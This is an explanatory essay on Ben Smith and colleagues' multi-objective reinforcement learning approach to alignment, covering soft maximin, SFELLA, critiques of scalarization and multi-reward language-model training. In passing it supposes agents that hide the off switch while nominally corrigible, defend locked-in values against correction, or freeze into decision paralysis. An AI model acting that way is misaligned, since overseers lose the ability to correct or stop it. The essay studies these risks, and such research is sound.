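# Objections to Ben Smith's multi-objective approach to AI alignment, and the replies

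## What Smith and his co-authors propose

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Most reinforcement learning uses only one reward. Since 2021 Ben Smith, a psychologist and neuroscientist, has argued with Roland Pihlakas, Robert Klassert and Peter Vamplew that one is too few for a system that has to respect human values. They would use multi-objective reinforcement learning, giving the agent a separate reward for each thing people care about and having it choose actions that don't pursue any one objective at the expense of the rest. This is one proposal among many in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.

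Suppose a household robot has two objectives, the tidiness of the house and the comfort of the people asleep in it. If it earns +1 for tidiness by putting a pair of shoes away, but −2 for comfort by dropping one on the stairs, its reward vector for that step is the list (1, −2). Rewards at a single step are a poor guide to action, because an action such as fetching the vacuum cleaner tidies nothing until the robot switches it on. So the robot also learns how much total reward it can expect from then on if it takes each available action. That expected total is the action's Q-value, and with two objectives every action has two Q-values. The robot cannot rank pairs of numbers the way it ranks single numbers, because vacuuming may be better for tidiness and worse for comfort. Scalarization turns each pair into one number so that the robot can rank the actions. The simplest way is to add the entries.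 Smith's team chose a different way, and much of the later argument is about what that choice achieves.

Smith came to the problem from the study of motivation. He took his doctorate in psychology at the University of Southern California in 2018, then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Oregon. On the Future of Life Institute's page *Benjamin Smith*, he mentions an earlier paper in which he argued that a model of rats' behaviour needs several objectives to fit the data. He similarly argues that a machine that can competently trade off several objectives is less likely to be misaligned than any system trained on one. Pihlakas is an independent researcher and AI software architect with a psychology degree from the University of Tartu. He says in the profile *Roland Pihlakas* that he has worked on multi-objective value problems for almost twenty years. Klassert was at a physics institute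 in Heidelberg when the project began.

The three formed a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where new collaborators try safety research together. The 2021 camp ran online for four months, and *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* lists Vamplew as the team's research mentor. His field is reinforcement learning with conflicting objectives, according to Federation University's page *Professor Peter Vamplew*. The team built its experiments on code he supplied. He had argued some years earlier that human-aligned AI is a multi-objective problem, and Smith later joined Vamplew (2022) in a reply to David Silver and colleagues, who had defended the single reward.

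### The case for several objectives

In September 2021, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert made their case to the alignment community in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* and asked for criticism. They described themselves as "moderately convinced" that the approach deserved exploring. They started from existing work on low-impact agents, which have a primary objective, such as making money, and a safety objective that penalises them for disturbing anything unrelated to the job. The safety objective usually takes priority. Smith and his co-authors wanted to extend this arrangement so that every objective would act as a safety objective for all the others.

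An agent that pursues only human happiness might shut humanity up in a comfortable cage. Adding human autonomy as an objective would count against that outcome. An agent that pursues the fulfilment of people's preferences might likewise cause suffering along the way, which a happiness objective would count against. Smith and his co-authors include fairness, diversity, predictability and a willingness to be interrupted in their longer list of candidate objectives. They say the protection works if the designers have identified all the fundamental things people care about, which is an important condition because an omitted objective can't restrain the agent.

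They are concerned about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people (or machines) make it a target. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) argue that several measures might help, because the agent puts less pressure on each one if the measures are not too closely correlated and the rule for combining them stops any one from dominating. This is a plausible reason for doing the research, but they say they did not test it.

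Smith and his co-authors' worry about Goodhart's law rests on their view that human values are plural and that nobody has found an indisputable way to reduce them to one quantity. Philosophers disagree about what makes an outcome good, legal systems serve several ends at once, and one person's moral intuitions conflict with each other. Even bodily needs are hard to reduce to one quantity, since a surplus of food does not make up for a lack of water.

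In the essay, Smith and colleagues argue that "human preferences" may not refer to any single thing, which is a problem for the proposal to give an agent the one broad goal of satisfying them and let it work out the balance. The phrase doesn't specify whose preferences count, or whether they are the ones people state or the ones their behaviour reveals. A person's present preferences can also differ from their later ones. Making the goal concrete enough to act on means settling these questions, which risks leaving out something that matters. More intelligence would not help the agent if there were no fact about what "human preferences" meant.

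This reply does not rule out every single-goal design. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed agents that remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning about it. Such an agent could represent a clash of values as uncertainty about which action people prefer, and ask them when that uncertainty grew large. The 2022 paper lists this among its limitations and leaves open whether such learning would remove the need to model competing values explicitly.

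Smith and his co-authors have a more modest argument for readers who still favour one goal. An agent that tries to satisfy human preferences will find that the preferences are many, so it will acquire many sub-goals and have to balance them. Researchers could learn how those sub-goals would trade off against each other by studying agents with explicit multiple objectives. The argument holds even if a single final goal turns out to be enough. But it is only a reason to study multi-objective agents, and someone could accept it without wanting to build one.

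### Which objectives

"Several objectives" is not yet a design, and in November 2022 Smith considered three ways of filling in the list.

One option is to build human values into the agent directly. The designers might take self-direction, pleasure and security from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of universal values, or they might balance whole moral theories against each other. Smith's main worry is lock-in. A very capable agent would defend the values it started with against later correction, and our descendants might resent our values as much as we would resent those of two centuries ago. He thinks locking in several values would be less bad than locking in one, especially if they were abstract and overlapped enough to leave few gaps.

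The designers could instead have the agent satisfy human preferences and balance different ways of measuring them. Smith uses himself as an example. He says he wants to spend very little time on Twitter, but he spends more than that. Both what he says and what he does seem relevant to how an assistant should help him. This design fixes the methods of measurement but lets the values change as people do, so Smith considers lock-in a smaller danger. Some danger remains, because a fixed weighting of two crude measures could capture what a person stably wants less well than a subtler model would.

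The remaining option combines a practical task, such as raising economic output, with the properties that safety researchers ask for. The agent should be interpretable, meaning people can understand how it works, and corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off. Smith saw a problem with this option too, since an agent might technically satisfy corrigibility by never blocking the off switch, yet hide the switch where nobody will look. He suggested rewarding degrees of corrigibility instead of using a yes-or-no test, so that the agent has reason to make the switch as easy to reach as possible. A large enough economic gain might still outweigh the safety objective, unless the designers made corrigibility an absolute constraint or capped how much economic gains could count.

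Smith ranked the safety properties as most promising, the measures of preference next and the explicit human values last. He offered the ranking tentatively and asked readers whether some combination would do better. The ranking is a little at odds with the essay of the year before, which relied heavily on the plurality of human values. The design he came to prefer is the closest of the three to the low-impact agents that the essay started from.

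### From several Q-values to one action

The technical proposal is a rule for choosing among actions once the agent has a list of Q-values for each. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, presented it at a workshop in July 2021, and the 2022 journal paper developed it. The agent goes through these steps:

1. It learns a separate Q-value for each objective, correcting each estimate from the rewards it receives on that objective.
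2. When it has to act, it passes every Q-value through a concave function, a curve that rises ever more slowly as the value grows and falls ever more steeply as the value drops.
3. It adds up the transformed values for each action.
4. It takes the action with the highest total, apart from occasional exploratory moves while it is still learning.

In the workshop paper, the designer also multiplies each objective by a scaling factor before the transformation. The authors left every factor at 1 in their experiments.

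The curve does the work. One version comes from Matthias Rolf, who proposed it in 2020:

f(v) = −exp(−v)

Here v is the Q-value on one objective and exp is the exponential function. At six in the morning, the robot in the earlier example can either run the vacuum cleaner (action A), which scores 5 for tidiness and −2 for comfort, or lay the breakfast table quietly (action B), which scores 1 on each. Plain addition gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 2, so the robot vacuums. Rolf's function turns the 5 into about −0.01 and the −2 into about −7.39, which gives A a total of about −7.40. It turns each 1 into about −0.37, which gives B a total of about −0.74. B now has the higher total, so the robot lays the table.

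Rolf's function has a drawback. Its value never rises above zero, so once an objective is doing fairly well, further gains on it count for almost nothing. No amount of tidiness could ever rescue action A. Smith's team wanted an agent that guards against losses and still responds to large opportunities, and the function they came to prefer treats gains and losses by different formulas. They named it split-function exp-log loss aversion, or SFELLA:

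f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = −exp(−x) + 1 otherwise

The logarithm, ln, grows slowly but without limit. Under SFELLA, a gain of 3 scores about 1.4 and a loss of 3 scores about −19. In the robot's case, A scores about −4.60 and B about 1.39, so B wins again. But A could now overtake B if its tidiness score rose from 5 to roughly 2,400. In his Future of Life Institute statement, Smith describes the intended behaviour in similar terms, as accepting a bad result on one objective "only where positive objectives vastly outweigh negative ones".

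Smith and his co-authors also propose functions related to SFELLA. Exponential loss aversion adds 1 to Rolf's function and ranks actions identically. A linear-exponential version, −exp(−x) + x + 1, gives large gains nearly their full weight. The last, squared error based alignment, leaves performance objectives unchanged and replaces each alignment objective x, which can never be above zero, with −x². It suits objectives that measure distance from a target, including homeostatic ones like body temperature, where too much is as bad as too little. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) has since made homeostatic objectives central to a set of safety tests.

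Smith and his co-authors call the whole family soft maximin. Under a strict maximin rule, an agent judges each action only by its worst score. With dozens of objectives, almost any action does badly on something, so a strict agent would often do nothing. The soft rule gives the worst score the most weight but still counts the others. It also differs from the method Vamplew and others had been using, a thresholded lexicographic ordering, in which the agent attends to performance only after its safety objective reaches a set threshold. Smith and his co-authors objected that designers may not know the right threshold in advance, and that it is odd to care intensely about an objective just below the threshold and not at all just above it. In their small simulated worlds, SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded method on three of four tasks.

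The four steps do not account for past reward, which can affect the best action when the function is curved. If the robot has woken the family twice this morning, a third disturbance should count for more than the first, but a Q-value that estimates only future reward does not reflect this. The usual solution is to let the agent keep a running total of past reward on each objective, as the 2022 paper does in some of its experiments. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that such an agent still needs its reward signals, or some substitute for them, after training has ended, whereas an ordinary single-objective agent can then do without them.

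The proposal faces three objections. The first, which a reader raised in the comments under the 2021 essay, is that an agent that combines its scores into one number before acting is just a single-objective agent with a more complicated objective. The second concerns how to choose and scale the objectives, a difficulty that Smith and his co-authors list themselves. If comfort is measured in units ten times as large, −2 becomes −0.2 and 1 becomes 0.1, and the robot goes back to vacuuming at dawn. The third is that a well-designed training signal does not determine what goals the trained system will develop. This objection applies to any method that works through rewards, whether it uses one objective or many.

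## Whether combining the objectives turns them back into one

One comment under the 2021 essay by Smith and colleagues questioned whether the approach is really multi-objective. The commenter asked whether an agent that uses a function S to combine an action's list of Q-values, V, is just doing ordinary single-objective reinforcement learning with S(V) as the objective. Changing the shape of the function or adding more objectives gives a different S, but the agent still chooses between actions by comparing a single number for each.

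The commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, also wanted to keep the values separate, though not for the sake of the curved functions that Smith's team was developing. The comment gave two other reasons. A person can inspect V to see why an action scored well, and can change S while the agent is running. The commenter thought that no single objective, however complicated, could offer either benefit. The comment seems to be by Byrnes because his post from earlier that year, *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, recommends separate rewards for the same two reasons.

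Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, go further, arguing in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward can account for intelligence in general. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), quote their view that a single reward signal "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" and their preference for one general method over methods built for special cases. Sutton's earlier "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, recall that after their 2015 talk on the subject, Sutton told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

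The commenter argued that when an agent that already has V chooses between actions, it ends up ranking them by one number. Silver and his co-authors made a claim about training, which implies that an agent could receive one number from the start without losing anything important. The replies answer Silver's claim much better than the commenter's.

### Where the combination happens

Smith replied that his agents combine their objectives when they select an action, not when they receive a reward and learn from it. He would accept the "single-objective" label for an agent that combined its rewards before learning. Beyond that, he thought the choice of label was semantic.

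Another of the essay's co-authors added that designers can apply the curve either to the reward at each step or to the Q-values, and that the resulting agents behave differently. Suppose an action loses the robot 2 points of comfort now and earns 2 back a minute later. The action's comfort Q-value is 0 (ignoring any discount for the delay), which SFELLA leaves at 0. If the designers apply SFELLA to each reward instead, the loss scores about −6.39 and the gain about 1.10, so the robot avoids the action. The co-author considered this version more risk-averse and fairer to individual moments, but slower to learn.

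Whether the agent combines the objectives before or after learning matters only because S is curved. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* acknowledges that if S is plain addition, an agent that predicts each component and adds up the predictions behaves exactly like one that predicts the total. In the version that applies SFELLA to the rewards, only addition remains after that step, so the agent behaves the same whether it adds before or after learning. By Smith's own test, that version is single-objective learning with a more complicated reward. The version that curves the Q-values, which his team preferred, passes the test.

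Even there, selection and learning are not fully separate. In Q-learning, an agent updates its estimate for an action by adding the reward just received to the Q-value of the best next action, and it uses S to decide which action is best. If S favours quiet actions, the tidiness value of walking to the hall becomes the tidiness the robot can expect if it continues quietly from there. This limits the benefit of changing S while the agent runs. If the family goes away for the weekend and someone sets the weight on comfort to zero, the robot immediately weighs its options differently. But its Q-values are still estimates of what happens if it acts quietly afterwards, and it takes time to update them.

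### What one reward cannot express

Vamplew's group made a different argument, that some aligned behaviour is "difficult or impossible" to get from a scalar reward, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it. Not all of the examples show that it is impossible.

A weighted sum of the objectives can rule out a balanced policy whatever the weights. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, or complete ways of behaving, which earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the first objective has a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the lopsided policies always scores at least 5, so no weighting picks the balanced one. Taking the minimum of the two entries instead gives scores of 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced policy wins. SFELLA also prefers it, by 3.22 to 2.40. Vamplew and colleagues describe policies like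 (4, 4) as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of policies that no alternative beats on one objective without doing worse on another.

This rules out weighted sums as a general solution, but not scalar rewards. The designers could work out the minimum and give the agent the result. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider this option using a rule that maximises one objective provided another reaches a threshold. An agent might cross the threshold early and later fall below it, so nobody knows the true score until the task ends. The agent therefore learns from a single reward at the end, which is slow. It also needs running totals of its past rewards.

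Vamplew and colleagues concede that slow learning does not contradict the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Slow learning may also be a smaller problem than they suggest. The designers could calculate S from the agent's totals so far and reward the agent at each step with the change in S. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, these rewards add up to the correct final score. The agent would still need the running totals, but so does a multi-objective agent with a curved S.

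The limit is firmer when outcomes depend on chance. Let S be the minimum again, and suppose an action leads to (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability. Under expected scalarised return (ESR), the agent combines the objectives within each outcome and then averages the results. The minimum is 0 in both outcomes, so the gamble is worth 0. Under scalarised expected return (SER), the agent averages each objective first, which gives (5, 5), so the gamble is worth 5. A guaranteed (4, 4) is worth 4 under both methods, so an ESR agent chooses it over the gamble, while an SER agent chooses the gamble.

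SER seems reasonable if the gamble recurs every day and the two entries stand for two housemates who each get their way half the time. ESR seems better if the gamble happens once and leaves somebody with nothing.

Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent that receives an already combined reward can pursue only ESR. If the two outcomes have rewards a and b, an even gamble between them is worth (a + b)/2, which can't exceed the larger of a and b. Under SER, the gamble is worth 5 and each outcome is worth 0, so no scalar reward for those outcomes can reproduce that ranking.

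That is a counterexample to Sutton's remark if it can be reasonable to prefer a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes. Standard expected utility theory rules this out. A defender of scalar rewards could also argue that the example leaves out something people value, such as a fair chance, and that a complete description of the outcomes would include it. The disagreement is then about which preferences are legitimate, and the mathematics doesn't settle that.

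SER also causes a problem for Smith's own design. A Q-value is an average over possible outcomes, so an agent that applies SFELLA to its Q-values is following SER. Suppose it is offered an even gamble between (10, −5) and (−5, 10). The average is (2.5, 2.5), which SFELLA scores at about 2.51, so the agent prefers the gamble to a certain (1, 1), which scores 1.39. Yet one objective is certain to lose 5, and SFELLA scores either actual outcome at about −145. The agent therefore accepts a guaranteed loss when it can't tell which objective will suffer, even though SFELLA is meant to guard against losses. Applying SFELLA to the rewards before averaging would prevent this in a one-step gamble, but a single reward can reproduce that version.

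Averaging can mislead an agent even in a deterministic environment. Suppose the agent's last step is a choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Both score 0 under the minimum, so it may sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Its estimate for the step before then drifts towards (5, 5), so it chooses that path over a guaranteed (4, 4) and ends up with a score of 0. An agent trained on the minimum as a single reward would have learned that the final choice was worth 0. Other agents besides Smith's share this weakness. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, describe combining vector Q-values with a utility function as a common approach.

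Objectives can also differ in how they treat time. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days. Suppose the robot adds its objectives together but discounts future comfort by half for each hour of delay and future tidiness by a tenth. A unit of comfort three hours away is then worth 0.125 now, and a unit of tidiness 0.729. The relative weight of the two objectives changes with the delay, and a scalar reward that depends only on the present situation can't reproduce this in general without extra information, such as the time since the start.

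An agent with separate Q-values can easily use a different discount rate for each objective, but it may not stick to its plans. At noon, it prefers 1.5 units of tidiness at three o'clock to 2 units of comfort at the same time, because their discounted values are 1.09 and 0.25. At three o'clock, it prefers the comfort because neither reward is discounted any more.

### Rankings without a number

The co-author who distinguished rewards from Q-values also described lexicographic ordering as "truly multi-objective" because the agent compares the vectors directly, without aggregating anything. Vamplew and colleagues also cite this ordering as a kind of utility that no scalar value can represent.

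They are right when the objectives vary continuously. Suppose a function assigned a number to every pair of safety and performance scores, with higher numbers for better pairs. At each level of safety, there would be a gap between the number for performance 0 and the higher number for performance 1. The gaps for different safety levels could not overlap, because any gain in safety outranks every difference in performance. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so every safety level would have its own fraction. But there are as many safety levels as real numbers, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such function exists.

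This matters less in practice. If safety takes only whole-number values and performance runs from 0 to 99, the formula 100 × safety + performance ranks outcomes that involve no uncertainty in exactly the lexicographic order. If safety is measured on a continuous scale, exact ties are rare, so performance would almost never affect a strictly lexicographic agent's choices. Designers therefore add thresholds, which bring back the difficulties Smith's team was trying to avoid.

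The co-author suggested a compromise with two groups of objectives, one for alignment and one for performance. The agent would combine objectives softly within each group and give the alignment group priority. This resembles constraint programming, in which a solution has to satisfy certain conditions before its score matters. It would also avoid an unwieldy ranking of dozens of objectives.

A lexicographic agent has no S(V), so the objection, taken literally, doesn't apply to it. A critic could still call the agent's one fixed ranking of actions its single objective. But by that standard any agent that chooses consistently has a single objective, so knowing that an agent has one would reveal little about how it works.

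### Changing the trade-off

The commenter's two benefits still hold, because neither depends on the form of S. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that learned from one reward covering travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the engineers have to redefine the reward and the car has to learn again. A car that learned about each factor separately could already have policies for many weightings and switch to a suitable one at once. Vamplew's group calls this multi-policy learning. It also deals with the out-of-date Q-values described earlier, because the agent has learned what would follow under each version of S.

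Multi-policy learning is a substantial addition to Smith's four steps. Vamplew and colleagues expect multi-objective learning to generally need more computation, and increasingly so as objectives are added, but they think learning many policies at once could reduce the experience an agent needs when preferences change. They also argue that keeping values separate allows better explanations. A robot could report that going left took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone, whereas an agent with one combined value could report only that left scored higher.

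Smith and Vamplew also draw on biology, saying that one region of the human brain may represent different goods in something like a common currency, but that the exchange rate changes when a person is hungry or thirsty. In his reply to the commenter, Smith wondered whether the brain has any single mechanism for combining objectives. A changing exchange rate doesn't by itself answer the objection, because a function that takes hunger as an input is still a single function. The car is a better case for separate values because people outside the system decide to replace S, in ways the designers need not have foreseen.

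### Several rewards in training language models

Developers of language models now face a version of the same question, because they often train a model on several rewards at once, such as rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a reasonable length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a weighted sum as the usual way to combine them, and gives the example of Kimi k1.5, whose developers added a weighted length reward to the original one. Research on this practice tests whether adding up the rewards early discards something useful, though it doesn't test soft maximin itself.

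Many developers train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each gets a total reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. So when the other response earns nothing, a response that earns both rewards gets no more encouragement than one that earns a single reward.

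Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. Reward totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41. A further step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, gives a general proof that adding rewards before normalising them maps many different reward vectors to the same training signal.

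The lost information seems to matter at least some of the time. Liu and colleagues found that replacing GRPO with GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. On the AIME mathematics competition, another small model scored 29.4% with GDPO, compared with 23.1% with GRPO, and wrote fewer over-long answers. They report that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO, but their tables include several cases where GRPO was ahead on accuracy by less than a percentage point.

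GDPO still ends in a sum, however. Suppose four responses receive rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). GRPO treats the first three alike. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the first about 0.63 and the next two about 0.37, because fewer responses got the first reward. This distinction depends on how rare success was in the group, which may have nothing to do with what people care about.

GDPO can lose all the differences among responses when it adds their normalised scores. If three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, and with equal weights they cancel when added. Liu and colleagues incorrectly say that GDPO would preserve the differences in this case.

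Olaleye (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, makes the link to the collapse objection explicit. His method normalises the rewards and corrects for correlations between them, so that variation they share doesn't count twice. He derives the single scalarised objective that the method follows if the normalising statistics stay fixed, and shows that this objective can give a reward a negative weight. With three rewards, the method achieved 3.8% more training reward than GDPO but slightly lower accuracy on held-out problems.

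One of the GDPO experiments supports Silver. Liu and colleagues wanted a model to prioritize correctness over brevity. Reducing the weight on length to three quarters or a half made little difference, so they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This rule is close to a thresholded lexicographic ordering, and they built it into an ordinary reward.

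Other methods keep the rewards apart for longer. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply each reward to the words it concerns, so the penalty for a formatting error falls mainly on the part of the response that caused it. A single total reward for the whole response can't do this. They report faster training and better results than the comparison methods on database queries, complex instructions and tool use.

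*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in keeping the rewards separate. Its system, PRISM, learns a separate policy, or way of responding, for each reward, plus one that represents failure on any of them. When PRISM writes, it adds up the reward policies' word scores, with adjustable weights, and subtracts the failure policy's scores. In tests on science questions with three models, GDPO beat plain summing by 3.5 points on one model, was level on another and was 0.7 points behind on the third, so its advantage is less reliable than Liu and colleagues' results suggest. PRISM came first on all three. Its reported lead of 8.0 points on the second model looks like an arithmetic slip, because the component scores in the same table imply about 2.6.

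PRISM does not refute the collapse objection either. Liang and colleagues derive PRISM from a single objective, a weighted sum of the rewards minus a penalty for failing on any one of them, so with fixed weights it optimizes one combined goal. But a user can change the weights without retraining the model, and the commenter on Smith's essay thought a single objective could not give that kind of control.

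## Whether choosing and scaling the objectives remains the hard part

Separate objectives make it easier to change a trade-off later, but somebody still has to decide what the objectives are, how to measure them and how much a unit of each should count. A commenter under the 2022 post by Vamplew and colleagues agreed that people know a lot about human values that an AI system needs to learn, but asked for a use of multi-objective learning that was more than "an obvious consequence of breaking your reward signal into several channels".

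A related objection, not aimed at Smith, came up in a forum thread about agents that maximise expected utility. One participant thought that an agent with many objectives would be much safer than one with a single simple objective. Another answered that if only a few of the objectives concerned human values, those values might get only a small share of the universe. Those few objectives might also each have to concern human values in "exactly the right way", so a longer list could just mean more things to get right. A further reply was that it should be substantially easier to get part of a system's motivation right than all of it.

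In Smith's design, exaggerating a negative score can distort decisions far more than exaggerating a positive one. Under SFELLA, scoring an objective at 100 instead of 1 adds about 3.9 to an action's total, which might tip a close decision. Scoring it at −5 instead of −0.5 subtracts about 147, which will block almost any action. Smith recognised this problem in his November 2022 post, using the philosophers' term "utility monster" for a being whose satisfaction counts for so much that it deserves all the resources. He wrote that his functions ignore positive utility monsters but exaggerate negative ones.

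### Missing and badly defined objectives

Suppose the household robot notices that the family's cat sheds on the carpet and wakes people at five in the morning, so it shuts the cat out for good. Tidiness and comfort both improve. The cat's welfare isn't one of the robot's objectives, so harming the cat doesn't count as a loss, however steep the penalty for losses is.

Smith replied in 2022 by proposing a great many partly overlapping objectives, which he called "objective overprovisioning", and pairs of measures that pull against each other, such as autonomy and pleasure. If the list had included the children's happiness, the robot might have kept the cat indoors even though the designers never thought about cats. Smith's reply seems right, but the extra objectives help only when harm to a neglected value also affects something on the list.

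Vamplew and colleagues, by contrast, claim that a vector of rewards and a function for combining them are "more intuitive" to define than a single complicated reward. They argue that designers should therefore make fewer mistakes, and could specify several reward signals independently as a further safeguard. In the comments, one of the authors added that a set of ethical rules could supply one entry in the vector. Rival ethical frameworks could also each have an entry, and the agent would look for the best compromise when the frameworks disagreed.

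The claim is plausible for the entries, since an engineer can define fuel use without thinking about passenger comfort. It is less convincing for the combining function, where the engineer still has to make the hard comparisons between fuel and comfort. Vamplew and colleagues offer the claim as an opinion, and the evidence they mention is about tuning. In a 2021 study of how to stop agents causing side effects, Vamplew's group found that for some problems a single-objective agent was much harder and slower to tune to behave safely than a multi-objective one. That is a practical advantage, but the researchers had already defined what counted as a side effect.

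Defining even a single objective can also be difficult. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent with an objective to preserve other people's autonomy would not seek power at their expense, but they would need to define autonomy. An assistant might run someone's affairs so well that the person has more options than ever but no longer makes any decisions, and it isn't obvious whether the autonomy score should go up or down.

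### Units and zero points

Even with a complete list of objectives, their scales still have to be calibrated. Measuring comfort in units ten times as large doesn't change how badly the family sleeps, but vacuuming at dawn (A) now scores (5, −0.2) and quietly laying the table (B) scores (1, 0.1). Rolf's function, −exp(−v), gives A a total of about −1.23 and B about −1.27, so the robot vacuums. SFELLA also ranks A higher, by a wider margin of 1.57 to 0.79.

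A weighted sum also depends on units, but changing them only changes the weights. With a curved function, changing the units also changes how the rule behaves, so the units determine how soft the soft maximin is. The exponential curve is almost straight near zero, so an agent whose scores are all tiny will practically add them up. When the scores are large, the worst one outweighs the rest, and the agent behaves like the strict maximin agent that Smith's team was trying to avoid.

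The choice of zero point also matters. If the designers keep the original units but measure comfort from a terrible night instead of an ordinary one, both comfort scores rise by 3. A becomes (5, 1) and B becomes (1, 4). SFELLA scores them at about 2.48 and 2.30, so the robot again chooses to vacuum, because waking the family now counts as a small gain instead of a loss. Smith and colleagues want the agent to compare each action with doing nothing as well as with the alternatives, which suggests that zero should stand for inaction. That convention is sensible, but it requires the robot to know what would happen if it did nothing, and in a kitchen with a pan on the stove, doing nothing may be the worst option.

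Smith and his coauthors designed SFELLA for scores that mostly fall between −3 and 3, and acknowledge that the scores in their test worlds varied much more widely. They propose multiplying each objective's scores by a constant so that their average distance from zero is 1. An agent might also learn these constants and adjust them as it sees more rewards. They did not implement any of this in the 2022 paper.

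Rescaling would make comfort come out the same whichever unit the designers started with, but the result would depend on a judgement about what is typical. The constant would magnify a trivial disturbance in a house of heavy sleepers, where comfort hardly ever changes, and shrink each disturbance in a house where something wakes people every night. Smith and colleagues also mention earlier work that set the scale by the penalty for some mild action. That ties the unit to something a person can judge, but somebody then has to pick an equally mild action for every objective.

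Overprovisioning makes calibration harder. In the version of the example with large comfort units, SFELLA prefers vacuuming. If five measures that always agree replace the one comfort measure, A's total falls to about 0.68 and B's rises to about 1.17, so the robot lays the table. The designers may have added the extra measures only to close gaps, but they have also multiplied the weight on comfort by five.

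### When a large gain outweighs safety

The published formulas show how large an economic gain would have to be to override corrigibility, as Smith feared it might.

Under Rolf's function, an objective that starts at zero can add at most 1 to the total, while a loss of 3 subtracts about 19. No improvement in economic output alone could make up for such a loss on corrigibility, although twenty objectives that each gained 3.1 could together.

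SFELLA has no such ceiling. To offset a loss of size L on one objective, another has to rise from zero to exp(exp(L) − 1) − 1.

| Loss on the safety objective | Gain needed to offset it |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 594 |
| 3 | about 194 million |
| 4 | about 1.9 × 10²³ |

Whether a required gain of 194 million is prohibitive depends on the units. If the agent's economic objective is measured in dollars, a project of fairly ordinary size would offset a corrigibility loss of 3. If the designers measure corrigibility in units ten times as large, hiding the off switch counts as a loss of 0.3, and a gain of 0.42 is enough to offset it. So the function protects corrigibility very strongly or hardly at all, depending on the units, and it gives the designers no help in choosing them.

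### When no action is good enough

If a designer responds by giving losses more weight, the opposite failure can occur. Each objective gains an effective veto, and Smith expected the vetoes to accumulate as the list grew. If an action had a 5% chance of doing serious harm on any given objective, independently of the others, about 10% of actions would meet a veto with two objectives, 64% with twenty, and over 99% with a hundred. Overlapping objectives would tend to veto the same actions, so the real figures should be lower, but they should still rise as objectives are added.

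If every available action scores worse than doing nothing, the agent does nothing, which Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis. Agents with a single objective can have this problem too. In a separate forum comment, Smith considered an agent that has one utility function and refuses to act if there is any chance of a negative result, and noted that such a chance may always exist. He suggested making that agent averse to losses instead of forbidding them.

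Smith and colleagues propose that the multi-objective agent ask a human if the curved function rejects the action that plain addition would have chosen and no other usable plan remains. Suppose the breakfast table is already laid, so the robot can only vacuum or wait. Plain addition gives vacuuming 3 and SFELLA gives it −4.60, while waiting scores 0 under both. Vacuuming scores higher under plain addition and waiting scores higher under SFELLA, so the robot asks. If waiting had scored higher under both, the robot would have waited without asking.

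Smith suggested something similar in a comment under a post by Schimpf and Fluri (2022), *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, which came out of a later AI Safety Camp. When a system could finish its job only by causing a large side effect, it would report the conflict to a supervisor, who could let it proceed by writing that side effect into the primary objective.

Schimpf liked the proposal but replied that almost every decision involves a conflict, if only because doing one thing means not doing another. Applied strictly, the proposal would therefore hand nearly every decision back to people. He thought it more promising for a system that makes only a few decisions, and asked whether a person could understand a very capable system's plans well enough to approve them.

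Smith agreed that understanding the plans was harder than he had first thought. To reduce the number of questions people would have to answer, he suggested that the system learn from their past answers, predict how they would settle a new conflict, and go ahead when it was confident enough. People could correct its predictions.

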